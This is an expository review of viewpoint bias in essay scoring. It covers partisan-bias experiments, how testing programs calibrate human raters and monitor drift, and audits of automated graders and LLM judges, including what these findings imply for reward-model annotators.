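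### Partisan bias outside the classroom

Experiments on political judgment in general have found a much clearer effect. Ditto, Liu and colleagues, in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, combined 51 experiments with 18,815 American participants. In each experiment, people evaluated closely matched information that either suited their politics or did not. In a classic example from 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper had supporters and opponents of capital punishment rate the quality of invented studies of whether it deters murder. The methods stayed the same, but both groups rated the research more highly when its results supported their view. Cohen (2003) had Democrats and Republicans read identical welfare policies, and both liked a policy more when they believed their own party in Congress supported it.

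The average correlation between political fit and a favourable evaluation was 0.245, equivalent to a difference of about half a standard deviation between ratings of welcome and unwelcome material. Liberals and conservatives were almost equally biased, with correlations of 0.235 and 0.255 respectively. The effect was statistically significant in 39 of the 51 samples, though its size ranged from almost zero to 0.696. Selective publication may have inflated the average. The 42 published studies averaged 0.266, while the nine unpublished ones averaged 0.139, equivalent to a little over a quarter of a standard deviation.

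Lord and colleagues varied what the text concluded, while Cohen varied who endorsed it. Ditto and colleagues found significant bias in both types of experiment and no significant difference between them, although they warn that there were too few studies for firm conclusions about such differences. People therefore respond to the conclusion itself, which Woodzicka and colleagues' experiment could not test.

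Balanced panels remove a viewpoint effect only if both camps are equally partisan, so the near-equality of the two sides supports using them. Suppose liberals rate liberal-friendly texts 0.48 standard deviations above equally good conservative-friendly ones, and conservatives favour the conservative-friendly texts by 0.53. These are the averages from the meta-analysis, converted from correlations. A panel with equal numbers of each would favour the conservative-friendly texts by only about 0.02. A panel that was three-quarters liberal, as Woodzicka and colleagues' sample was, would favour the liberal-friendly texts by 0.23. But the two sides are nearly equal on average over many topics. On a single question, one side may care far more than the other, and Ditto and colleagues' estimates are consistent with a gap that varies in either direction from study to study.

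Half a standard deviation is probably too high an estimate for essay scoring. Some of the experiments asked people whether they endorsed a policy or approved of a politician's behaviour, and honest answers to such questions, unlike essay scores, are supposed to depend on a person's politics. Ditto and colleagues also left out experiments using persuasive essays that differed substantially in content between the two sides, because such essays are only loosely matched. This makes the estimate cleaner but excludes texts much like those that graders and reward models have to score.

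Some of the apparent bias might be rational. A reader who already has good evidence that free buses raise ridership has reason to suspect an error in a study that found the opposite. Ditto and colleagues reply that the quality of a study's method does not depend on what the reader already believed, and they excluded experiments that measured only general attitudes. They concede, however, that such explanations are very hard to rule out completely. The dispute matters less for essay scoring than for psychology. If a score is meant to measure the strength of an argument as written, a grader who deducts a point because the conclusion seems improbable has created a viewpoint effect, even if the suspicion is reasonable.

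### Why studies of grading find less

Studies of grading may have found less bias than laboratory experiments partly because they were weak tests. Woodzicka and colleagues' experiment had about a 30% chance of missing an effect of half a standard deviation, and it did not vary the position argued. Grade records combine essays with exams and problem sets, which obscures any penalty on the essays. But graders may also be less biased than the people in laboratory experiments, for several possible reasons.

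Graders use rubrics, which may reduce bias. In *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* (Quinn, 2022), teachers graded identical writing samples that they believed were by a Black or a White child. Racial stereotypes seemed to influence the grades less when teachers had specific criteria in advance. But the study tested bias about the writer's identity, and rubrics may be less effective against bias about a position, because graders can ignore who wrote an essay but must assess its argument. If a criterion is whether the evidence is convincing, a grader's own opinion can affect the answer. Participants in the capital-punishment experiment were also judging a specific quality, the soundness of the research, and were still biased. A criterion that a grader can check, such as whether the essay answers an opposing argument, should leave less room for opinion.

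Al-Gharbi argues that professors also have practical reasons to be lenient. They dislike grading, dislike arguing with students about grades even more, and do not want poor teaching evaluations. They see undergraduates as passing through, and attribute disagreements to youth and inexperience. They have more at stake with doctoral students and colleagues, who may shape the field for decades, and al-Gharbi points to evidence of political discrimination in doctoral admissions, peer review and hiring. If this is right, the fairness of undergraduate grading depends on these circumstances and may not extend to other kinds of judging. The evidence on peer review is worrying because peer review, like grading, is expert judgment of written work.

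The remaining possibility is that professors guess the purpose of an experiment and grade more carefully than usual. Woodzicka and colleagues suggest that teachers have practice controlling their biases, and that explicit party labels would prompt them to do so. This cannot be the whole explanation. Many of the experiments in the meta-analysis were just as openly political, and their participants were still biased, so professors would have to be better than other people at correcting themselves, or more anxious to look fair. Guessing the purpose of an experiment also doesn't explain why grade records contain so little sign of bias.

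No study here separates these explanations. Researchers could separate them by giving professors and other adults the same political essays, with and without a rubric.

### Trained raters and preference annotators

The most direct test of viewpoint bias in essay scoring would be to record trained raters' opinions and then have them score matched essays on both sides of a question. None of the studies above did this. Musgrave and Rom's experiment comes closest, but its subjects were course instructors, whereas scoring programs train their raters to a common standard and monitor them afterwards. ACT's promise that a candidate's choice of perspective will not affect the score may well be true, but the research on professors neither confirms nor refutes it.

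None of these studies linked the politics of preference annotators to the responses they chose. The PRISM dataset would be a good place to start, because it pairs people's ratings of chatbot responses with survey answers about the raters. Until someone makes that link, the size of the effect among annotators can only be inferred from other groups.

Annotators probably resemble the participants in the partisan-bias experiments more than they resemble professors. They have no students to placate or teaching evaluations to worry about. They often choose the response they prefer rather than apply a rubric, and some forms do not allow ties. But developers give them instructions and check their work, and most of the responses they compare have nothing to do with politics.

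Suppose annotators are as biased as the average participant in Ditto and colleagues' meta-analysis, three-quarters of them are liberal, and their impressions of two equally good texts vary independently by one standard deviation. By a rough calculation, they would pick the liberal-friendly text about 56% of the time. That is close to the 55% in the free-bus example, which was enough to produce a reward lead of 0.2. With the smaller effect from the unpublished studies, they would pick it about 54% of the time.

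Screening annotators for strong opinions may not reduce the bias. In Quinn's experiment, neither the teachers' implicit racial attitudes nor their explicit ones were detectably related to how differently they graded the two writing samples. Political opinions may predict bias better than racial attitudes did, since people usually know which side of a question they are on. But developers who want to find biased annotators would do better to test annotators' choices on matched essays than to rely on a questionnaire.

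## How scoring programs calibrate raters and control drift

Scoring programs check raters by looking at the scores they give to actual essays, before they score anything that counts and for as long as they keep working. *Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, 2010) and *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021) describe how this works at ETS, which runs the GRE. Programs use these checks to find raters who misread the rubric, make too many errors or change their standards. Whether a program would also find a rater who is strict only with essays against free buses depends on which essays it uses as checks.

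### From training to live scoring

ETS trains its raters with a rubric, sample essays and practice scoring, much as the American school assessment with more than 1,300 raters did. Wolfe, Matthews and Vickers compared online and face-to-face training in *The Effectiveness and Efficiency of Distributed Online, Regional Online, and Regional Face-to-Face*. The three groups of raters, who went on to score 400 student essays, showed no clear differences in the quality of their scores or in how many qualified, but online training was considerably faster.

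Before scoring real responses, a new rater must pass a calibration test. The rater works alone, scoring a set of essays whose scores content experts have already agreed on. In McClellan's account, a rater who does not match the experts often enough gets more training and one more try, and a rater who fails twice cannot score during that shift. Those who pass must calibrate again at the start of every shift.

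These tests are often short. In the school assessment studied in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, raters had to match the experts on at least 70% of the responses in one of two sets of ten, and they failed a set if even one score was two points off. A rater who matches the experts only 60% of the time, and never misses by more than a point, would still have about a 62% chance of passing at least one set. Ten responses also have to cover the whole score scale, which leaves little room for essays on both sides of a question.

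Once live scoring starts, the program mixes in validity responses, which have agreed scores but look like any other response. According to McClellan, at least two experts independently verify each of these scores, and they choose clear examples of each score level. McCaffrey and colleagues report that about one response in 20 was a validity response on a writing test with an experienced and stable group of raters, and one in ten on a social studies short-answer test that people scored only during a yearly field test. When a rater scores a validity response incorrectly, the scoring leader, an experienced rater in charge of a small team, discusses the error with the rater and starts checking more of that rater's work.

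Leaders also reread essays that their raters have scored, which ETS calls backscoring or backrating. On the writing test, each leader supervised 12 raters and reread at least one or two essays per rater in every session, concentrating on raters who did badly on the validity responses. The leader can explain an error immediately, but backscoring compares the rater with one other person's judgment, not with an agreed score.

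In double scoring, two raters score the same response independently. Palermo reports in *The Quest for Consistency* that American state assessments typically do this for 10–20% of responses. Double scoring cannot reveal an error that both raters share, but McClellan points out that because the program picks the responses at random, they include the borderline cases that validity responses leave out.

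If the two scores are too far apart, the program gets another reading, which is called adjudication. On the writing test, one score came from a person and the other from a scoring engine, and if they differed by more than one point, a second person scored the essay. The program then averaged all three scores, because its analyses suggested that this was the most accurate method. The GRE has used a similar comparison between the human score and e-rater's, called a check-score model in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014). Averaging reduces the effect of a biased score but does not remove it. If a reader who dislikes an essay's conclusion gives it a 3, and the engine and the second reader both give it a 5, the average is 4.3, which keeps a third of the two-point deduction.

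### Evidence on calibration and drift

Daily calibration takes time that raters could spend scoring, so ETS researchers tested whether it was necessary. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019) had 46 experienced raters score up to 630 essays each. The effect of calibrating on the first day lasted for at least three scoring days. The researchers concluded that less frequent calibration was unlikely to make GRE scoring less accurate, although the type of essay prompt may make a difference. New raters might need more practice, and the study's mix of good and bad essays may not have matched live scoring.

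Breaks from scoring do seem to affect accuracy. Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018), in *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?*, modelled the accuracy of GRE raters using the time they spent on each response, how many days in a row they had scored and how many days had passed since their last session. In live scoring, raters were less accurate after longer gaps. The two studies are compatible if raters remember the standard while they score regularly and gradually forget it when they stop. In that case, it would make sense to require calibration after a break instead of every day. But remembering the rubric better is unlikely to reduce viewpoint bias much, because that bias does not come from forgetting the rubric.

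Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, tried to correct drift during scoring. They estimated raters' severity in five successive periods of scoring an essay from the Golden State Examination and gave the results to the table leaders, who interpreted them and reported to the raters. The raters drifted towards the mean, so their standards became more alike. Hoskens and Wilson had planned to compare raters who received feedback with a control group, but the comparison failed. They believed the cause was contamination at the level of the table leaders. The experiment therefore does not show whether feedback helps.

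Convergence improves accuracy only if the average rater is right. If most raters mark down essays against free buses, a fair rater who moves closer to them becomes less fair. Hoskens and Wilson also found signs that raters overused extreme scores or preferred particular scores, but these habits were hard to detect in short periods. A habit that affects only essays on one side of one question would probably be even harder to detect.

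*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* draws on far more data, with 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to 15,087 validity responses. On a scale from 0 to 2, the raters' scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.15 points. Differences between raters accounted for only about 3% of the variation in these errors, differences between test items for 3% and differences between teams for 1%. Differences between individual responses accounted for 22%. The remaining 71% was residual variation, which includes anything peculiar to one rater's reading of one response. The raters as a group did not become more or less accurate over time, though individuals varied from day to day.

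The raters' education, scoring experience and current work as teachers made no detectable difference to their accuracy, but their performance in the qualifying test did. Raters who had missed by two points in a qualifying set later made errors 0.02 points larger, on average, than colleagues who had matched the experts equally often. Errors were also 0.012 points larger on evening shifts. These effects are tiny, which suggests that stricter hiring criteria would not have improved the scores much.

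The 3% figure measures how much raters differ in average accuracy across all responses, so it does not rule out viewpoint bias. A rater who penalises one position in a few responses hardly affects it. If raters penalise different positions, most of the effect ends up in the residual. If most raters penalise a position that the experts do not, responses taking that position seem unusually hard to score, and the effect is counted as a difference between responses. If the experts penalise it too, the raters' scores match theirs and the bias goes undetected. The study related accuracy to features such as vocabulary and cohesion, but not to the position a response took. It also left out full essays, which give a reader's opinions more room to affect the score than short responses do.

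Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarizes research that included full essays, from a multi-state program from 2016 to 2018. Essay raters became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Overall, drift changed students' scores by less than one point on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points. This is reassuring about general severity, but the total could be just as small if raters had become stricter with essays arguing one side of a question and more lenient with essays arguing the other.

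### Rescoring old essays

Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, distinguished drift within a scoring session from differences in standards between sessions. Programs check whether standards have changed from one year to the next by trend rescoring, in which this year's raters rescore a sample of old responses. The writing test that McCaffrey and colleagues describe did this annually with 2,000 responses from the previous three years. Staff mixed them in with the current ones, so the raters did not know which were old.

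Suppose a program picks 100 old essays, 50 that got a 3 last year and 50 that got a 4. When this year's raters score the old 3s, 10 get a 2, 30 get a 3 and 10 get a 4, so their average is still 3.0. Of the old 4s, 20 get a 3, 25 get a 4 and five get a 5, averaging 3.7. The average for all 100 essays has fallen from 3.5 to 3.35, as if the raters had become stricter.

Some of that fall may not come from a change in the raters' standards. A few of the old 4s were probably weaker essays that got a generous reader, and a second reader in the same year would also have scored them lower. The program should therefore check last year's double-scored essays. If essays that got a 4 from their first reader averaged 3.7 from their second, this year's raters are applying the same standard to the 4s. If the second readers' average was 3.9, this year's raters are 0.2 points stricter.

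The writing test used a simpler rule. Staff flagged a task for drift if the new average for essays at any original score differed from that score by more than 0.25 points. The old 4s in the example would trigger a flag even if the standard had not changed. A false flag was not a serious problem, because staff investigated flagged tasks rather than automatically changing scores.

When programs choose old essays to rescore, they often pick equal numbers at each score so that rare scores are well represented, but the usual statistics assume a random sample. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) shows that this sampling can distort exact agreement, which is the share of essays that get the same score twice, and the t-statistic, which divides the average change in score by its standard error. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor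 the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) finds the same problem with kappa.

One of McClellan and colleagues' examples has only two scores, high and low, and the raters' standard stays the same. An essay with a high score gets a high score again 90% of the time, and an essay with a low score gets a low score again 60% of the time. In the original scoring, 80% of essays got the high score. The statistics nevertheless change with the mix of old essays in the sample:

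| Old essays with a high score | Exact agreement | Kappa | High scores on rescoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84% | 0.50 | 80% |
| 90% | 87% | 0.41 | 85% |
| 70% | 81% | 0.525 | 75% |

Compared with the original mix, a sample with 90% high scores makes exact agreement look better and kappa look worse. It also makes the raters seem stricter, while the sample with 70% high scores makes them seem more lenient.

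*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which half the essays get a 1 and half get a 2 on rescoring, whatever their old scores were. If the sample has 50 old 1s and 50 old 2s, the average does not change. With 10 old 1s and 90 old 2s, it falls by 0.4 points, with an absolute t-statistic of 6.8. With 80 old 1s and 20 old 2s, it rises by 0.3 points, with an absolute t-statistic of 4.7. Analysts usually treat anything above about 2 as significant, so depending on the mix of old scores, they could conclude that the same raters had become much stricter, become more lenient or not changed.

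To avoid this, Donoghue and Sgammato analyse each old score separately. For essays that first got a 3, for example, they compare this year's scores with the second scores that such essays received in the original year. They then combine the results across score levels. In simulations with 50 to 1,000 rescored essays, this method worked and the usual one did not. Donoghue and colleagues had earlier considered reweighting the rescored sample to match the original mix of scores. That gives the statistics the right expected values, but the usual significance tests may still be wrong.

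An auditor looking for viewpoint effects has to watch the mix of positions just as closely. Suppose this year's raters, rescoring old essays, take half a point more off those against free buses than last year's raters did, and treat all the others the same. The overall average falls by 0.05 points if a tenth of the essays oppose free buses, and by 0.25 if half do. Separate results for each side would show where the change happened, but they would not reveal a penalty that both years' raters applied equally, because trend rescoring detects only change.

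### Correcting raters, scores and rubrics

Retraining is the mildest way to correct a rater. Under McCaffrey and colleagues' guidance, a rater whose accuracy falls below a preset threshold gets training aimed at the specific weakness, or leaves the pool temporarily or permanently. Retraining works best if the rater has misunderstood something, and McClellan describes the leader's conversations with raters as a way to correct misunderstandings of the rubric. But a rater with a viewpoint bias may understand the rubric well, and a leader who discusses one low score at a time may never notice that the low scores all went to essays arguing the same side.

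Removing a rater doesn't change the scores that rater has already given. A program can cancel those scores and have other raters rescore the responses. McClellan calls this a serious and costly step, which leaders take only after consulting the assessment team. Palermo says corrections should reach all students equally. If a program double-scores a fifth of responses and a supervisor settles the disagreements, one student's mistaken 0 may become a 1 while another student with an equally good answer keeps the 0. Palermo suggests that programs double-score every response, adjust scores statistically, or use rescoring to deal with clear errors and inaccurate raters.

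The simplest statistical adjustment uses trend rescoring. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) explains that the average difference between the old and new raters determines how much the program adds to or subtracts from this year's scores. The adjustment is meant to make the two years comparable, even if last year's scoring was less accurate. Changing every score by the same amount cannot correct a viewpoint effect. Suppose a tenth of the essays oppose free buses, and this year's raters score those essays half a point lower than last year's raters did. The program will add 0.05 points to every score. The opposing essays will still be 0.45 points too low, and the others will now be 0.05 points too high.

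When many raters make the same error, the fault may lie in the rubric, the sample essays or the task. The Center for Assessment describes a rubric that originally required a "thorough and accurate explanation" for a score of 3, with at least two details from the passage that clearly supported the argument. It was revised to require only the right concept and two supporting details. Changes of this kind improved agreement between raters by up to 30%. Criteria that are easier to check should also leave less room for opinion. But this rubric was for answers about a reading passage, so experts could list the right concept and details in advance. To do the same for an essay on free buses, they would have to decide what the essay should argue.

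Scores can also change for good reasons. McClellan gives the example of Pluto, where a revised definition can turn a wrong answer into a right one. New evidence on bus ridership could similarly justify a lower accuracy mark for an essay that deserved a high one a few years ago. Content experts then have to decide whether the program can still use the task to compare scores across years.

### What raters learn about opinions they dislike

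ETS expects some of its tasks to be controversial. *Guidelines for Constructed-Response and Other Performance Assessments* (Baldwin, Fowles and Livingston, 2005) gives the example of a three-minute speech in which the student must present a clear and well-supported position on a current, controversial topic. Some raters will disagree with the position the student presents.

ACT promises candidates that their choice of perspective will not affect their scores, but ETS's published advice on raters is less specific. In it, McCaffrey and colleagues recommend materials that help raters recognise their biases and keep them out of their scores. They also recommend bias training for all raters, especially when raters can infer a test taker's demographic characteristics. Their advice on training does not cover how to score a competent essay whose conclusion the rater finds offensive. In a discussion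 of African American English, WestEd's *Machines imitating humans scoring systems and the risk of bias* also calls for bias and sensitivity training, saying that training scorers to match a validity set is not enough. Individual programs may have more explicit rules in their internal training materials.

Raters who are unsure about a response can often pass it on. In the school assessment with 1,329 raters, raters could transfer a response to their team leader with a note. This is sensible for confusing responses but not for offensive opinions. If raters regularly passed on essays with unpopular conclusions, a small group of leaders would score most of those essays, and any bias the leaders had would affect nearly all of them.

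McCaffrey and colleagues recommend that sample essays cover different approaches and, where possible, reflect the test takers' native languages, ethnicity and cultural backgrounds. They also recommend a rater pool that is diverse in gender, race and ethnicity. Neither recommendation mentions political opinion, and their advice on monitoring raters does not include comparing scores by the position an essay argues. None of the research on drift and calibration described above reports results by position either, so it offers no public evidence that any program monitors scores this way.

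One likely reason is that a program can ask candidates for their gender or native language when they register, but someone has to read an essay to find out which side it takes. Many essays also take a qualified position that is hard to classify. These obstacles are much smaller for validity responses, because experts already read each one closely.

### How a biased rater passes the checks

Suppose a rater often takes a point off essays that oppose free buses, and so matches the experts on only 40% of them, compared with 80% of other essays. If none of the calibration essays or validity responses oppose free buses, the rater's record will show 80% accuracy and no sign of the bias. If two of 20 validity responses oppose them, the rater's expected accuracy is still 76%. That drop is too small to notice, because the standard error for 20 responses is about 9 percentage points.

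The preference for clear examples makes the problem worse. A penalty of 0.4 logits lowers a borderline essay's chance of the higher score by about 10 percentage points, but lowers a clear example's chance by only about two points if it starts at 95%. Detecting the penalty with clear examples would require four to five times as many essays as with borderline ones.

Routine maintenance may also remove the essays most useful for detecting viewpoint bias. On the writing test, staff flagged any calibration or validity response on which fewer than 60% of raters matched the agreed score. An expert then reviewed it and could remove it or turn it into training material. Low agreement often means that the agreed score is wrong or the essay is ambiguous, but it could also mean that many raters dislike the essay's conclusion. A reviewer who does not consider this may discard evidence of a viewpoint effect.

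Second readings are unlikely to expose a rater who takes a point off essays that argue a view the rater opposes. A leader who rereads one or two essays per session will rarely see enough from one side to notice a pattern, and may share the rater's opinion. In double scoring, if the other reader gives the essay the score it deserves, the two scores differ by only one point, which is too little to trigger adjudication.

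A program could close much of this gap by including validity responses on both sides of disputed questions, some of them borderline, and calculating each rater's average error separately for each side. In the school assessment, the average rater scored about 485 validity responses, which could be enough. If a fifth of these had been on disputed questions and evenly split between the sides, the program would have had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rater who was 0.23 points harsher on one side, on the scale from 0 to 2. With a 5% significance level, it would also have wrongly flagged about 66 raters on average if all 1,329 were fair, so leaders would need to reread more of the essays that flagged raters scored before acting.

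The agreed scores would also have to be free of the penalty. Otherwise a fair rater will look too lenient and may fail the calibration test.

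## Audits of automated essay graders

If raters take half a point off essays against free buses, the scoring engine that best predicts their scores will do the same. An LLM judge can also have its own biases. Researchers have audited automated graders for general severity and for bias related to a writer's identity or style, the group a text discusses, or the text's supposed source. They have tested much less often whether an essay's position changes its score.

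### Learning from biased scores

In *Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings*, Amorim, Cançado and Veloso (2018) gave an early demonstration that biased scores affect the scoring engines trained on them. They collected 1,840 essays by Brazilian high-school students, written for a national examination. One rater had scored each essay on five criteria and written a comment justifying the score.

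Amorim and colleagues looked for signs of bias in these comments. A linguist compiled lists of Portuguese expressions that suggest subjectivity, such as words for regret or strong emphasis, and the researchers measured how close each comment's wording was to each list. They trained five engines on the scores and grouped the essays by how far the engine's score was from the rater's. If a comment's mix of subjective language was unusual for its group, they treated the score as possibly biased. They then removed the essays with the most suspect scores and retrained the engines.

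The effect depended on which essays they used as the test. After they removed 30% of the training essays for the best engine, a small neural network, its agreement with ordinary raters fell from a weighted kappa of 0.446 to 0.386. But its agreement with expert scores on 50 other essays rose from 0.521 to 0.571. Three linguists had scored those essays under instructions to be impartial, and their scores were similar. A developer who ran only the first test would have rejected the version that agreed more with the experts. Similarly, a developer who corrects a reward model for viewpoint bias could reject the better model by testing only how well it predicts the original annotators' choices.

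The study is good evidence that biased test scores can mislead developers, but weaker evidence about the bias. Subjective language in a comment is only an indirect sign of a biased score, and removing scores that were careless rather than biased could have produced the same improvement. The study also did not record which positions the essays took.

Its engines could hardly have learned a viewpoint penalty anyway. They scored essays using features such as word count, spelling errors, connecting words and vocabulary shared with the prompt. Two essays on opposite sides of the bus question could match on all of these. A reward model is built from a language model that can identify which side an essay takes, so it can learn the penalty directly.

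### Approving and monitoring a machine scorer

Before a testing program uses a machine scorer, it compares the machine's scores with human ones. Many programs follow the guidelines of Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012). *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) summarises these guidelines as three thresholds. The weighted kappa or correlation between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70, which means that the machine accounts for about half the variance in scores. Agreement between machine and human should fall short of agreement between two humans by less than 0.10. The average machine score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score.

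Williamson and colleagues also say a program needs evidence of the consequences for subgroups. A program can check these by comparing the gap between machine and human scores across groups of test takers. Checks continue after approval. In *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters*, Wang and von Davier (2014) proposed methods for detecting changes in the severity of both ETS's engine and its human raters during live scoring.

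An engine can pass all three thresholds despite a large viewpoint effect. Suppose human scores are fair and have a standard deviation of one point, and scores from a second human rater and from an engine each correlate with them at 0.80. If a tenth of the essays oppose free buses and the engine then takes half a point off each of those, its average falls by only 0.05 standard deviations and its correlation with human scores falls to about 0.79.

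If half the essays oppose free buses, the average falls by 0.25 standard deviations and the engine fails the third test. But programs often rescale machine scores to match the mean and standard deviation of human scores. The engine would then pass, even though essays against free buses would still score almost half a point too low compared with the others.

Casabianca and colleagues examine a newer statistic, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE):

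PRMSE = 1 − E[(M − T)²] / Var(T)

M is the machine's score for a response, and T is the average score the response would get from a very large number of human raters. A PRMSE of 1 means that M predicts T perfectly. Giving every response the overall average score would produce a PRMSE of 0. PRMSE can reveal problems that the usual thresholds miss. On one test item, the weighted kappa was 0.86 and the average scores differed by only 0.01 standard deviations, but the PRMSE was 0.25.

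ETS calls T the "true score", but T includes any penalty that the raters share. An engine that copied this penalty would therefore get a better PRMSE than an otherwise equally accurate engine that did not.

### Twelve LLM judges on the same essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) audited LLM judges with the methods psychometricians use on human raters. Sunkavalli set out the main hypotheses and tests before collecting the data. The audit used 2,377 essays, of which 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam scored from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 were in English. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored the Portuguese essays at least three times each. Only eleven also scored the English essays, because one provider withdrew its model partway through.

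The judges differed widely in severity. On the ENEM essays, their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human scores (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below them (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation does not measure severity, because it stays the same when a judge takes an equal number of points off every essay.

Trained human raters differ much less than the judges. In each of the four sets of English essays, two trained raters' average scores differed by no more than about 1% of the score range, while the 11 judges' averages spanned 15–33% of it. This exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the highest and lowest of 11 averages will usually be further apart than two are, but the judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times that of the human raters.

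Moving to a newer model also changed the scores:

| Change of judge | Change in average ENEM score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were statistically significant. Some were increases and others were decreases, even within the Sonnet family, so a developer cannot predict how the next version will score.

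Differences in the judges' overall severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance in ENEM scores, and disagreements over particular essays accounted for another 14.3%. These disagreements matter more when a judge's scores serve as rewards, because severity applied equally to every essay cancels out. If some judges penalised a position and others did not, that difference would be part of the 14.3%.

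Viewpoint effects could therefore be quite large. The disagreements over particular essays have a standard deviation of about 59 points. If half the essays took one side of a question, and the judges' penalties for that side had a standard deviation of 40 points, the penalties would explain only about 12% of the variance in these disagreements. Sunkavalli did not classify the essays by position, so the analysis cannot confirm or rule out such effects.

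### Remedies and null results

Sunkavalli then tested several remedies that were not part of the original plan. The first measures the average gap between the judge's scores and human scores on a set of anchor essays, then corrects all the judge's other scores by that amount. The typical error (root mean square) on new ENEM essays fell from 191 points to 167 with ten anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Adjusting the spread of the scores as well as their average reduced it to 154.

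Judged against human scores, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays at a pass mark of 600. Correction with 100 anchors cut that share to 10% but raised the share wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still on the wrong side of the pass mark.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) found that LLMs often marked grammar and conventions more harshly than people did. Very small human-scored samples were often enough to detect this, but bias on higher-order traits typically took much larger ones. Viewpoint bias is more likely to affect higher-order traits, since a reader's opinion influences a mark for argument more than one for spelling. A single correction for all essays cannot remove a viewpoint effect, so a developer would need a separate one for each side of a question, which would probably take far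 more human-scored essays.

The second remedy is a monitor that works like trend rescoring. The old and new versions of a judge score the same 20 essays, and a statistical test compares the results. In simulations, the test detected each of the four larger version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change reliably took about 100 essays.

A 20-essay monitor would be much worse at detecting a change in viewpoint bias. The change in score from one version to the next varied between essays, with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points depending on the pair of versions. If the standard deviation is 75 points and the monitor has ten essays on each side of a question, the gap between the sides has to change by about 100 points for an 80% chance of detection.

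The third remedy is to ask the model for each trait's score in a separate call. This lowered the median measure of halo from 0.31 to 0.16 and reduced it in five of the six judges tested. Separate calls might keep a judge's bias against an essay's conclusion from lowering the organization score, but they would not protect the argument score, which the conclusion is most likely to affect directly.

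Several of Sunkavalli's expectations turned out to be wrong or unsupported. Correcting for severity did not reliably change which judges agreed best with people. The largest reversal in the rankings was 0.029 on the kappa scale, well below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. Sunkavalli also expected new versions to change severity without changing agreement, so that a developer who monitored only agreement would miss the change, but agreement also changed in four of the five cases.

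Averaging repeated scores made a judge more consistent but did not make it as accurate as a trained rater. The best judge's error was smaller than the typical difference between two trained raters on only one of the four English sets. Likewise, averaging ten scores from a judge with a viewpoint bias would make the result more precise without removing the bias.

Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether judges show more halo than trained people. A planned comparison suggested that the judges showed at least as much, but it used Portuguese essays for the judges and English ones for the people. When both scored the same traits on the same essays, there was no credible sign that the judges showed more.

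The human scores for the ENEM essays are a weak standard because they come from online practice platforms that released no information about individual raters. This affects any claim about how severe a judge is compared with people, but not the 219-point spread between judges. Rewording the rubric hardly changed the order of the judges from lenient to severe in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed it considerably in English (0.56), so an auditor should test the exact prompt that the developer will use.

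### The writer's identity

Two ETS researchers, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang, compared GPT-4o's essay scores with human scores by ethnic group. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, obtained their unpublished June 2024 draft and reported that they used 13,121 argumentative essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. Expert raters had already scored the essays from 1 to 6. GPT-4o was given the same scoring guide but no sample essays, and neither it nor the raters were given the students' ethnicity.

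GPT-4o gave the essays an average score of 2.8, while human raters gave them 3.7. The gap was about 0.9 points for white, Black and Hispanic students and about 1.1 points for Asian American students, who averaged 3.2 from GPT-4o and 4.3 from human raters. The researchers did not know why.

GPT-4o rarely gave high marks, which may be part of the reason. It gave only three 6s, while human raters gave 732. Asian American students had the highest human scores, so compressing the top of the scale would lower their scores the most. Sunkavalli found such compression on two of the four English essay sets, and the reverse on another. Comparing students from different groups whose essays got the same human score could test Johnson and Zhang's result. Because human scores contain random error, this comparison would slightly understate any penalty for the group with the better essays.

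Compression could also produce a false sign of viewpoint bias. If the best writers in a school mostly oppose free buses, a grader that rarely gives top marks will score the opposing essays lower than human raters would, even if an essay's position has no effect on its score. An auditor who compares gaps between human and machine scores has to allow for this.

Groups can also differ in their human scores for reasons other than bias. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* notes that lower human scores for Black students may reflect inequities in schooling as well as rater bias. It therefore examines whether ChatGPT treated groups differently than human raters did. This comparison doesn't require knowing the size of the real difference between groups, but it can't detect any bias that ChatGPT shares with the raters.

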